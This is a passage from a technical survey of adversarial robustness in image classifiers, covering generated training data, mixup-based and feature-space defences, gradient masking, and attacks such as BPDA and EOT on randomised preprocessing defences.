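Extra images raised both accuracies, though the training methods also differ in other ways. Rebuffi and colleagues, for example, pasted patches of one image into another. It is surprising that generated images help, because they add no new photographs. According to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained EDM only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They generated five million images and kept the one million that an existing classifier labelled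 most confidently. In each epoch, 30% of the training images were real and 70% were generated.

People cannot tell the two diffusion models' images apart, but Wang and colleagues report that training on the EDM images eliminated robust overfitting and narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy. This is plausibly because the network can no longer memorise the adversarial versions of a small fixed set of images.

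Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss under attack to the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. They let B and E depend on FID, a measure of how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones. The fitted formula also predicted the results on two datasets that they had left out of the fit.

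According to the formula, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. Their largest network, WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and reached 73.71%. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%.

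### The best results so far

The table shows the top entries in RobustBench, whose newest entries are from 2024. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, also found no model there from after 2024.

| Benchmark | Method and network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
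| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

MIMIR combines adversarial training with a task in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of an image. On ImageNet it only narrowly beats the runner-up, also a Swin-L, which has 59.56%. The difference is six images if both networks were tested on the standard set of 5,000.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen a lot since Athalye and colleagues called adversarial training difficult at that scale. In 2020, a ResNet-50 in the same ranking scored 34.96%. Much of the improvement coincided with a move to larger and newer network designs, so better training does not explain all of it. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is also only half the one for CIFAR-10.

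### Other kinds of change

All these figures apply to one norm and one budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and reports that the additional norms exposed failures that a single-norm test would miss. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art models are also vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, which can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

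Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the others between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which was trained with extra photographs, averaged 82.82% accuracy, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary one.

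Masking can also reappear when a network is tested under another norm. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy for their MNIST network against ℓ2 changes of length 4.5, but Vivek and Babu's PGD-trained MNIST network had adversarial examples at an average distance of 3.69. The threshold that Ford and colleagues observed in Mądry's network could explain much of the difference, because pixels far from the threshold would have almost no gradient for an ℓ2 attack to follow.

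### The cost in clean accuracy

A PGD-trained network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than an ordinarily trained one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 architecture had an accuracy on these images of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same architecture, where published figures existed. Accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.92 points for 41 CIFAR-10 models trained for the ℓ∞ norm, 13.96 points for ten CIFAR-100 models and 8.52 points for 30 ImageNet models. For nine CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the average difference was 4.04 points.

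The accuracy figures for ordinarily trained networks come from different papers and training recipes, so they are only roughly comparable. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy less in the best recent networks. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, against 94.78% for RobustBench's ordinarily trained network of the same design. But the robust network was also trained on millions of generated images, which the ordinary one was not, so the gap is probably smaller than the loss from adversarial training alone.

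### Compute, and images that fool people too

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network on images of 32 by 32 pixels took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024. This prediction extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figures are unreliable.

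To find out why there should be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 altered images that their best network had misclassified. On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of them. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image that the network did, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers counted 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

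The three people were on the research team, and they also misclassified some of the unaltered versions. But their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images, so the attack did affect what they saw.

These images are also evidence that the network's gradients are not masked. In 39% of the invalid ones, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. An attack following masked gradients would be unlikely to produce such a picture within the 8/255 limit.

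## Training on blended images and feature-space perturbations

Unlike PGD training, blending pairs of training images requires no attack and usually raises clean accuracy. Zhang et al. (2018) introduced the method in *Mixup* and reported that it also made networks more robust to adversarial examples.

Mixup takes two random training images x and x′, with labels y and y′ written as lists of class probabilities, and averages both with the same weight:

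$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y', \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

With α = 1, every blending weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a blend is 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture, the network is trained to give "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%.

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the blending inside the network. Let g_k be the part of the network up to layer k and f_k the rest. For each batch they pick a layer at random, blend the two images' internal representations there, and minimise

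$$\ell\Big(f_k\big(\lambda\, g_k(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g_k(x')\big),\ \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'\Big)$$

Manifold mixup is the same as ordinary mixup if the blended layer is always the input. On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the test error of an 18-layer residual network from 4.83% to 3.82%, and manifold mixup cut it to 2.95%.

### Why blending might move the boundary

Verma and colleagues had noticed that an ordinary network's decision boundary is often sharp and close to the data. Ordinary training does not specify the network's output between two images, so the predicted class can change right next to one of them. With blended images, the training target changes gradually from one class to the other, which puts the boundary halfway. If two images differ by 0.3 at every pixel value, the midpoint changes each value by 0.15, or about 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget of 8/255. A change of 8/255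 towards the other image covers only about a tenth of the distance, and the target there still assigns about 90% to the original class.

This argument covers only the lines between training images, while an attacker can choose any direction. Verma and colleagues make the same point and did not expect full robustness. They hoped the blended examples would overlap with adversarial ones, forcing attackers to search more widely.

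Verma and colleagues also had a reason to blend hidden representations. The same point in a hidden layer can lie between the representations of several pairs of images, with each pair implying a different target. These targets no longer conflict if the representations of each class do not vary in directions that lead towards other classes. For an idealised network with h units in the blended layer and d classes, they prove that in a perfect solution the representations of each class vary in at most h − d + 1 directions, or three if there are 12 units and ten classes. But the proof covers only the representations of training images. It does not limit how far a small change to the input can move a representation, which matters for resisting attacks.

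*How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* also argues on theoretical grounds that minimising the mixup loss approximately minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and uses this to explain why mixup helps against attacks such as FGSM.

### A high FGSM score and a passed masking check

The table shows the accuracy Verma and colleagues reported under white-box FGSM. They do not state the perturbation budget, and they took the PGD training figures from Mądry and colleagues, so the comparison with PGD training is rough.

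| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.32% | – | 21.49% |
| Mixup | 71.51% | 40.7% | 56.98% |
| Manifold mixup | 77.50% | 44.96% | 65.91% |
| PGD | 56.10% | – | 72.80% |

On CIFAR-10, manifold mixup appears to beat PGD training by 21 points. To check for gradient masking, Verma and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with no limit on the perturbation, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. Accuracy fell to 1% for mixup and 0% for manifold mixup, and Verma and colleagues concluded that masking was not the main reason for their results. They also reported that manifold mixup "did not significantly improve robustness" against PGD and other multi-step attacks.

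The check and the PGD result are compatible. An unlimited attack with 200 steps can move past a region of misleading gradients around the image, which FGSM cannot do. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives the example of a network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 77.0% under FGSM and zero under PGD, yet it too passed the unlimited test, because the unlimited attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

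Checking for the first warning sign by comparing FGSM with PGD would not have raised suspicion either, because PGD was the stronger attack, as it should be. The FGSM score of 77.50% was misleading, and only an iterative attack within the intended budget could show how little of it was robustness. Verma and colleagues ran such an attack.

Even the gain under FGSM is hard to reproduce. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, retrained both methods on CIFAR-100 and tested them with FGSM at 8/255. With the network design that Verma and colleagues used, accuracy was 11.11% after ordinary training, 29.91% with mixup and 26.91% with manifold mixup. With a larger network, the figures were 36.08%, 43.40% and 39.30%. Mixup scored higher than manifold mixup both times, the reverse of the original order. A different budget could explain the lower scores, but it less easily explains the change of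 order.

Kim and colleagues also developed their own blending method, which combines the most informative regions of two images, and added single-step adversarial perturbations to about a tenth of the images. The larger network then reached 52.82% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.82% under seven steps of PGD. When they stopped scaling the perturbations down by a random factor, accuracy rose to 56.84% under FGSM but fell to 8.81% under PGD, so choosing between the two versions by FGSM accuracy alone would have favoured the less robust one.

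### Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation

Two later methods perturb the training images within a budget, but choose the perturbation by its effect on the network's internal features instead of the classification loss. Zhang and Wang (2019) introduced the first, feature scattering, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. They wanted to avoid label leaking, so their perturbation does not depend on the true label. They also objected that ordinary attacks treat each image separately and push all of them towards the current decision boundary.

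Feature scattering moves a whole batch of images so that its features, taken as a set, end up far from those of the clean batch. The distance between a clean image xᵢ and a perturbed image x′ⱼ is one minus the cosine similarity of their features f. For the two batches, the distance is the cheapest way of matching one to the other, known as the optimal transport distance:

$$D = \min_{T}\ \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\left(1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|_2\,\|f(x'_j)\|_2}\right)$$

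Tᵢⱼ is the share of clean image i that is matched to perturbed image j, and every image must be fully matched. Each training update has three steps:

1. Move every image to a random point within its budget of 8/255.
2. Take one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of D, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Train on the perturbed images with their original labels, using label smoothing of 0.5, so that the target for the correct class is only about half.

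In PGD training, the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. Here the attack maximises D instead, so even the change that maximises D may not be the one that harms classification most.

Zhang and Xu's adversarial interpolation training (2020) also works on features. It perturbs each image so that its features become more like those of another image, and adjusts the label too. Zhang and Xu claimed 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Zhang and Wang claimed 60.6% for feature scattering under their strongest attack. PGD training reached about 45% at the time.

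Zhang and Wang also varied the perturbation while keeping the same label smoothing and other settings. The last two columns show accuracy against 100-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss or the logit-difference loss.

| Training perturbation | Clean | FGSM | Cross-entropy | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3% | 75.7% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Based on the true label | 86.9% | 64.4% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
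| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| PGD training, for comparison | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The 18.3% in the first row should have been a warning. Networks trained on random noise normally keep almost no accuracy under PGD, and label smoothing is the most likely reason this one kept so much. The change of loss was another clue, since it made little difference to the PGD-trained network but lowered feature scattering's accuracy by eight points, and by almost 16 on CIFAR-100, from 46.2% to 30.6%.

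Zhang and Wang tested for masking with transfer attacks. Accuracy was 88.7% on PGD examples from an undefended network and 81.0% on examples from a second network trained with feature scattering. Both figures are well above the 68.6% under white-box attack, so they concluded that the network had not learned to mask its gradients. But examples from undefended networks generally transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones, and the second network probably had the same misleading gradients as the first, so its examples would not have revealed the problem.

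### What AutoAttack left

Croce and Hein tested both networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows its component attacks, with Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network for comparison.

| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98% | 90.25% | 87.14% |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy | 64.42% | 71.40% | 44.75% |
| PGD variant, logit ratio, nine target classes | 37.29% | 37.54% | 44.28% |
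| FAB | 38.48% | 38.99% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 66.88% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 36.64% | 36.45% | 44.04% |

The claimed accuracies were too high by 24 points for feature scattering and 32 for adversarial interpolation. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it found more adversarial examples on both networks than the cross-entropy attack did. This is a warning sign of masked gradients that the transfer attacks had not revealed. On the PGD-trained network, Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks, as expected.

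About 36% is far above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network, so the feature-space perturbations produced real robustness. Ma and colleagues later tested both networks with their own set of four attacks and measured accuracies of 36.25% and 36.55%, so the AutoAttack figures are probably close to the networks' true robustness. Both networks were seven or eight points less robust than the PGD-trained one and about three points more accurate on clean images.

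### What misled PGD

The formula for the cross-entropy gradient helps to explain the failure. With p_i for the probability of class i and z_i for its logit, it is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Suppose label smoothing has trained a network to give the correct class a probability of 55% and each of the nine others 5%. The correct logit appears in all nine terms of the sum, so the untargeted attack gives a weight of 0.45 to lowering it and 0.05 to raising each wrong logit. The attack only needs to raise one wrong logit above the correct one, but the gradient splits the weight on raising wrong logits among all nine. A targeted attack gives equal weight to raising the target logit and lowering the correct one, which fits its much better results in the table.

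PGD with the logit-difference loss also overestimated robustness, so unequal weights are not the whole problem. Ma and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced gradients. The attack tries to lower the correct logit and raise a wrong one, but the gradient for one of these aims is much larger than the gradient for the other. In their example, a single input value starts at 0 and can change by up to 2 in either direction. The correct logit falls steeply as the value increases, while the wrong logit rises gently as it decreases. An attack on the difference follows the steeper slope to +2, where the classifier is still right, and misses the error at −2.

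They found the same pattern in the real networks. On both, 20 steps of PGD succeeded more often when the attack only tried to raise the highest wrong logit than when it also tried to lower the correct one. On a PGD-trained network, leaving the correct logit out of the objective weakened the attack, as it normally should. For one image on the adversarial interpolation network, the loss stayed flat in the direction that lowered the correct logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction, so the attack had to begin by making the network more confident in the right answer.

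With 100 steps, ordinary PGD left 69.35% accuracy for feature scattering and 73.05% for adversarial interpolation. Ma and colleagues' attack, which starts with one aim at a time, left 42.16% and 45.07%. A targeted attack with small fixed steps of 0.8/255 still left 66.30% for adversarial interpolation, while AutoAttack's targeted variant, which begins with steps of 16/255, left 37.53%. The large first steps probably help cross the flat region around the image, though the two attacks also use different losses.

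Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing, which both methods use, causes the overestimate. It cannot be the only cause, because when they added smoothing to PGD training, ordinary PGD overestimated robustness by less than seven points, compared with 27 or 28 here. They suggest that PGD training counteracts the effect because its examples push each image towards particular wrong classes, which stops the network from treating all wrong classes alike. Feature scattering chooses its perturbations without labels, so it may lack this protection.

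### The signs that Gomes found

Ma and colleagues write that the usual tests for obfuscated gradients cannot detect imbalanced gradients. Gomes nevertheless found signs of masking through simple comparisons. The feature scattering network was 71.5% accurate under FGSM and the adversarial interpolation network was 76.0% accurate, but both were only 39.0% accurate under AutoAttack. For the nine other published defences in the study, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 12.5 points.

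The model trained with adversarial interpolation kept 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the perturbation, where a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. The feature scattering model passed this test with 0%, even though its accuracy was more than 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM.

In Gomes's results, a larger budget also hardly helped the attacker. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell by only 6 points for feature scattering and 3.5 for adversarial interpolation, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other published defences. Under the gradient-free attack SPSA at 8/255, accuracy was 67% for feature scattering and 73% for adversarial interpolation, half a point lower than under PGD. An evaluator who relied on SPSA would have had little reason to suspect a problem, whereas Square Attack had lowered accuracy on both networks by about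 five points more than the cross-entropy attack.

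## Random transformations in training and at test time

Mixup blends images only in training, but some defences also blend them at test time. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020, averages each input with other images before the network classifies it. Many other defences resize, crop, compress or blur every input, or add noise to it. These changes are meant to destroy the attacker's pattern while keeping the picture recognisable.

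Most of these transformations began as data augmentation for training. At test time they become part of the function the attacker has to differentiate. With a random crop, the attacker computes the gradient for one crop, but the network classifies a different one. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Neither obstacle depends on the network's weights, so these defences obfuscate gradients by design.

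### Approximating a step that has no useful gradient

Against non-differentiable steps, Athalye and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defended network is f(g(x)), where g transforms the image and f is an ordinary network. The attacker runs the real g forwards. Since g should leave the picture almost unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient:

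$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In practice, the attacker computes an ordinary gradient at the transformed image and uses it to change the untransformed one. The individual steps are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

Reducing an image's colour depth to three bits shows why this works. The transformation rounds each colour value to one of eight levels, 1/7 apart. A value of 0.49 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43, and a tiny change to it doesn't alter the result, so the true derivative is zero. But if the network's gradient at the rounded image points towards a higher value, the attacker can raise 0.49 to 0.52, within a budget of 8/255. The value now rounds to 4/7, or about 0.57, so the transformation has turned a change of 0.03 into one of 0.14. About 44% of all possible values lie close enough to a rounding threshold for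 the attacker to push them across it within this budget.

The approximation should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

### Averaging over random transformations

Against random transformations, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a change that raises the average loss over all the transformations r that the defence might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m random draws:

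$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(\theta, r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta, r_j(x), y)$$

Each PGD step then follows the sign of this average, computed from new draws. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the transformations but not which one the defence will draw.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to break the defence by Xie and colleagues, which resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had attacked a small fixed set of them and measured 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly, but their attack had overfitted to that set. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible", though an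 attacker doesn't need to try every one. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times out of ten.

Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations for ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, colour-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two that rebuild the image. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other, image quilting, replaces small patches with patches from clean images. The best transformations kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack in the original tests. White-box attacks failed, which Guo and colleagues attributed largely to the attacker not knowing the random choices.

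Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against colour-depth reduction and JPEG, and both against the two rebuilding methods. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0% under the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues tested both Guo's and Xie's defences by placing the transformations in front of a standard Inception v3 network that had not been trained specifically on transformed images.

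### How much the randomness obstructed the attack

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), tested whether the averaging had been necessary. They reran earlier attacks with one random draw per step, sometimes using smaller steps or more steps. The attack on Guo's defence still succeeded on 99.0% of images, with 1,000 gradient computations instead of 30,000. The attack on Xie's defence succeeded on 100% of images with 200 gradient computations. Against three other randomised defences, between 96.1% and 100% of these attacks succeeded.

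Even without EOT, an iterative attack averages over the randomness, because each step follows the gradient for a different draw and the random parts largely cancel out over many small steps. EOT clearly helped only when the randomness was strong. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, 100 PGD steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Most of the older defences therefore hindered attackers less than the term "stochastic gradients" suggests, and their first evaluations mainly used weak attacks.

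Randomness can even help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the network misclassifies an image on 5% of draws, an attacker who submits it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares adding new noise to a classifier's input for every query with adding fixed noise. The version with new noise was less robust in every setting, and its accuracy kept falling as the number of attempts rose. Evaluators therefore must specify whether an attack succeeds after one error or only if the network errs consistently.

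### FenceBox

Some designers openly continued to obfuscate gradients after 2018. In *FENCEBOX*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) collected 15 transformations and described obfuscation as the way such defences work. They write that a good transformation should be non-differentiable and non-invertible, so that the attacker cannot obtain the gradients. The classifier never trains on the transformed images, because they thought retraining the network would take too many resources.

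*A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks*, by an overlapping team, had already proposed one of the 15 transformations, which shifts, rotates and rescales each image by small random amounts. It reported about 80% accuracy after 50 rounds of BPDA. The FenceBox tests used 100 ImageNet images and attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. The table shows accuracy for five of the transformations. The PGD attack ignores the defence, and the last two columns use BPDA. The PGD attack and the BPDA attack in the last column have the same ℓ2 budget.

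| Transformation | Clean | PGD | BPDA, 50 rounds | BPDA, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 98% | 66% | 82% | 73% |
| Random distortion over a grid | 95% | 73% | 76% | 52% |
| Feature distillation, based on JPEG | 97% | 77% | 54% | 39% |
| Colour depth of three bits | 92% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Random glass blur | 83% | 70% | 6% | 4% |

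In the second row, the attack that ignored the defence did slightly more damage than the one designed for it. The difference is only seven images, but BPDA was probably the wrong attack to use here. It assumes that the transformation leaves every pixel in place, whereas shifting and rotation move pixels. Both can be differentiated directly, so EOT is the natural attack.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and tested the grid distortion against EOT, which reduced its accuracy to 9%. They did not report the same test for the random shifts. However, Gao and colleagues used 50 ordinary PGD steps to attack a defence that rotated images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. A rotation of at most four degrees with moderate shifts and rescaling is unlikely to do much better.

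Qiu and colleagues built a stronger defence by combining the grid distortion, to obstruct BPDA, with feature distillation, a form of compression, to obstruct EOT. After 50 rounds of BPDA and EOT together, accuracy was 60%, and only 6% of images received the attacker's chosen label. They then tried a simpler attack that applied EOT to the grid distortion, ignored the compression, and checked whether the resulting image fooled the whole defence. This attack produced the chosen label for 40% of images after 50 rounds and 90% after 7,424 rounds.

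The simpler attack did much better than the supposedly stronger combined attack, which was probably badly tuned, so the latter's 60% is weak evidence about robustness. Qiu and colleagues argued that the simpler attack required too much computation to be practical. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected arguments of this kind, because making an adversarial example slower to find does not remove it. Applying the compression three times increased the number of rounds needed for a 50% success rate to more than 10,000, but this attack still did not use a gradient through the compression.

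The tests also included only targeted attacks, on the assumption that the defence would handle untargeted ones in the same way. An attacker can cause any wrong label more easily than a particular one, so a defender needs to test untargeted attacks.

The idea of combining transformations came from BaRT, a 2019 defence that randomises both the choice among 25 transformations and their settings. According to Gao and colleagues, Sitawarin and colleagues broke BaRT three years later with a complicated adaptive attack. The delay shows how hard such defences are to evaluate, and gives little reason to expect more transformations to make a network robust.

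### Why training on the transformations removes the protection

A designer who uses strong random transformations has another problem, because an ordinary network makes many mistakes on heavily altered images. The usual solution is to train it on images altered in the same way. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defence. If training succeeds completely, the network F gives the same answer for every transformation r:

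$$F(r(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and } x$$

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that teaching a model to recognise transformed inputs amounts to teaching it to ignore the transformation. The transformation then has no effect on the answer, so an adversarial example for the undefended network also fools the defended one.

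They work this out for inputs that are single numbers. Half the inputs belong to class +1 and follow a normal distribution around 1, and half belong to class −1 and follow one around −1. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x, and the attacker may move x by up to ε. The share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)}$$

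where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ². Without retraining, the inputs of class −1 now centre on 0, right at the decision boundary, and those of class +1 on 2. With Φ′(t) = Φ(t/√(1+σ²)), the surviving share becomes

$$\frac{\Phi'(-\varepsilon)+\Phi'(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)}$$

Retraining moves the boundary to 1, the new midpoint, and changes the share to Φ′(1−ε)/Φ′(1). If the defence then takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise cancels out and the classifier returns the sign of x again. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

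| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column, Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, rises when they add the defence and falls back to its original value as retraining and voting restore accuracy. They prove that in this setting the defence always adds less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant. The middle column shows that, in this example, the defended classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one. Its surviving share rises only because it already gets many vulnerable inputs wrong without an attack.

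In the example, training cannot improve the boundary because the sign of x is already the best classifier. A real network trained on noisy images does move its boundary slightly away from them, so training on transformed images may still help. The argument shows only that randomness at test time adds nothing once it no longer changes the network's output.

Gao and colleagues tested the argument on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. They defended it with up to six of BaRT's transformations and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. They attacked it at 8/255 with PGD, EOT and BPDA, before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised the defended network's accuracy on clean images to over 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The defence weakened as the network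 adapted, according to tests at several points during fine-tuning.

They repeated the experiment with Gaussian noise. When σ was 0.3 or more, targeted attacks on the original network almost never succeeded, but they became much more effective after fine-tuning. The original network had not learned to classify such noisy images, so an attacker also struggled to make it predict a chosen class. This part of its resistance was not robustness in any useful sense.

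The experiment did not cover all 25 BaRT transformations, because retraining for them would have taken too much compute. Gao and colleagues accept that random transformations can hinder attackers who know little about the defence and can make only a few queries. They also make an exception for methods that use noise to prove that a prediction is robust, since these do not depend on misleading the attacker.

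### The multi-resolution defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained on transformed inputs from the start. They shrank each CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged the copies, and stacked them with the original as 12 colour channels. They added random noise to every copy, shifted it by up to three pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on these stacks and applied the same random changes at test time, imitating the small movements of the human eye.

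They also noticed that an attack that fools the last layer of a network often leaves the earlier layers with the right answer. They therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined them with a rule called CrossMax. If Z holds the logits, with n for the layer and c for the class, the rule first computes

$$\hat{Z}_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} Z_{n,c'}, \qquad \tilde{Z}_{n,c} = \hat{Z}_{n,c} - \max_{n'} \hat{Z}_{n',c}$$

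and then gives each class its third-highest value across the layers. The two subtractions stop any single layer or class from dominating. When they combine separate networks instead, they use the median.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. They used a version of AutoAttack adapted to randomised classifiers. The CIFAR-100 result was more than five percentage points above that of the best adversarially trained network. They considered accidental gradient masking very unlikely, partly because of tests with different versions of CrossMax.

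Their results table gives reasons for doubt. They appear to have measured the headline accuracies by feeding the finished adversarial images back into the network with new random changes. The table also lists lower accuracies recorded after each of the two attacks.

| Network | Clean | Images fed back | After both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stacked resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
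| CIFAR-10, three combined networks with CrossMax | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, one network with CrossMax | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three combined networks with CrossMax | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

By the stricter count, the best CIFAR-100 result is 37.32%, below the adversarially trained network's 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so chance could shift the 71.88% by about eight points either way.

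CrossMax also makes the class scores hard for an attacker to optimise. The final score for each class comes from one layer at a time, and the layer changes as the attacker pushes the score up. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to a game of cat and mouse. In a test on ten ordinary networks at 4/255, accuracy was 22% with CrossMax, 4% without the two subtractions, and 0% with the subtractions in reverse order. These differences could mean that the rule combines the networks well, but they could also arise if the rule obstructs the attack.

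Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr concluded in November 2024 that the defence's randomness and its way of combining layers caused severe gradient masking. They reported that an adaptive attack with repeated rounds reduced accuracy to almost zero. But Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255 on the total change to an input. Each round started from the previous round's output and allowed another 8/255, so the total reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake. The paper by Zhang et al., now called *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still concludes that the defence is not robust.

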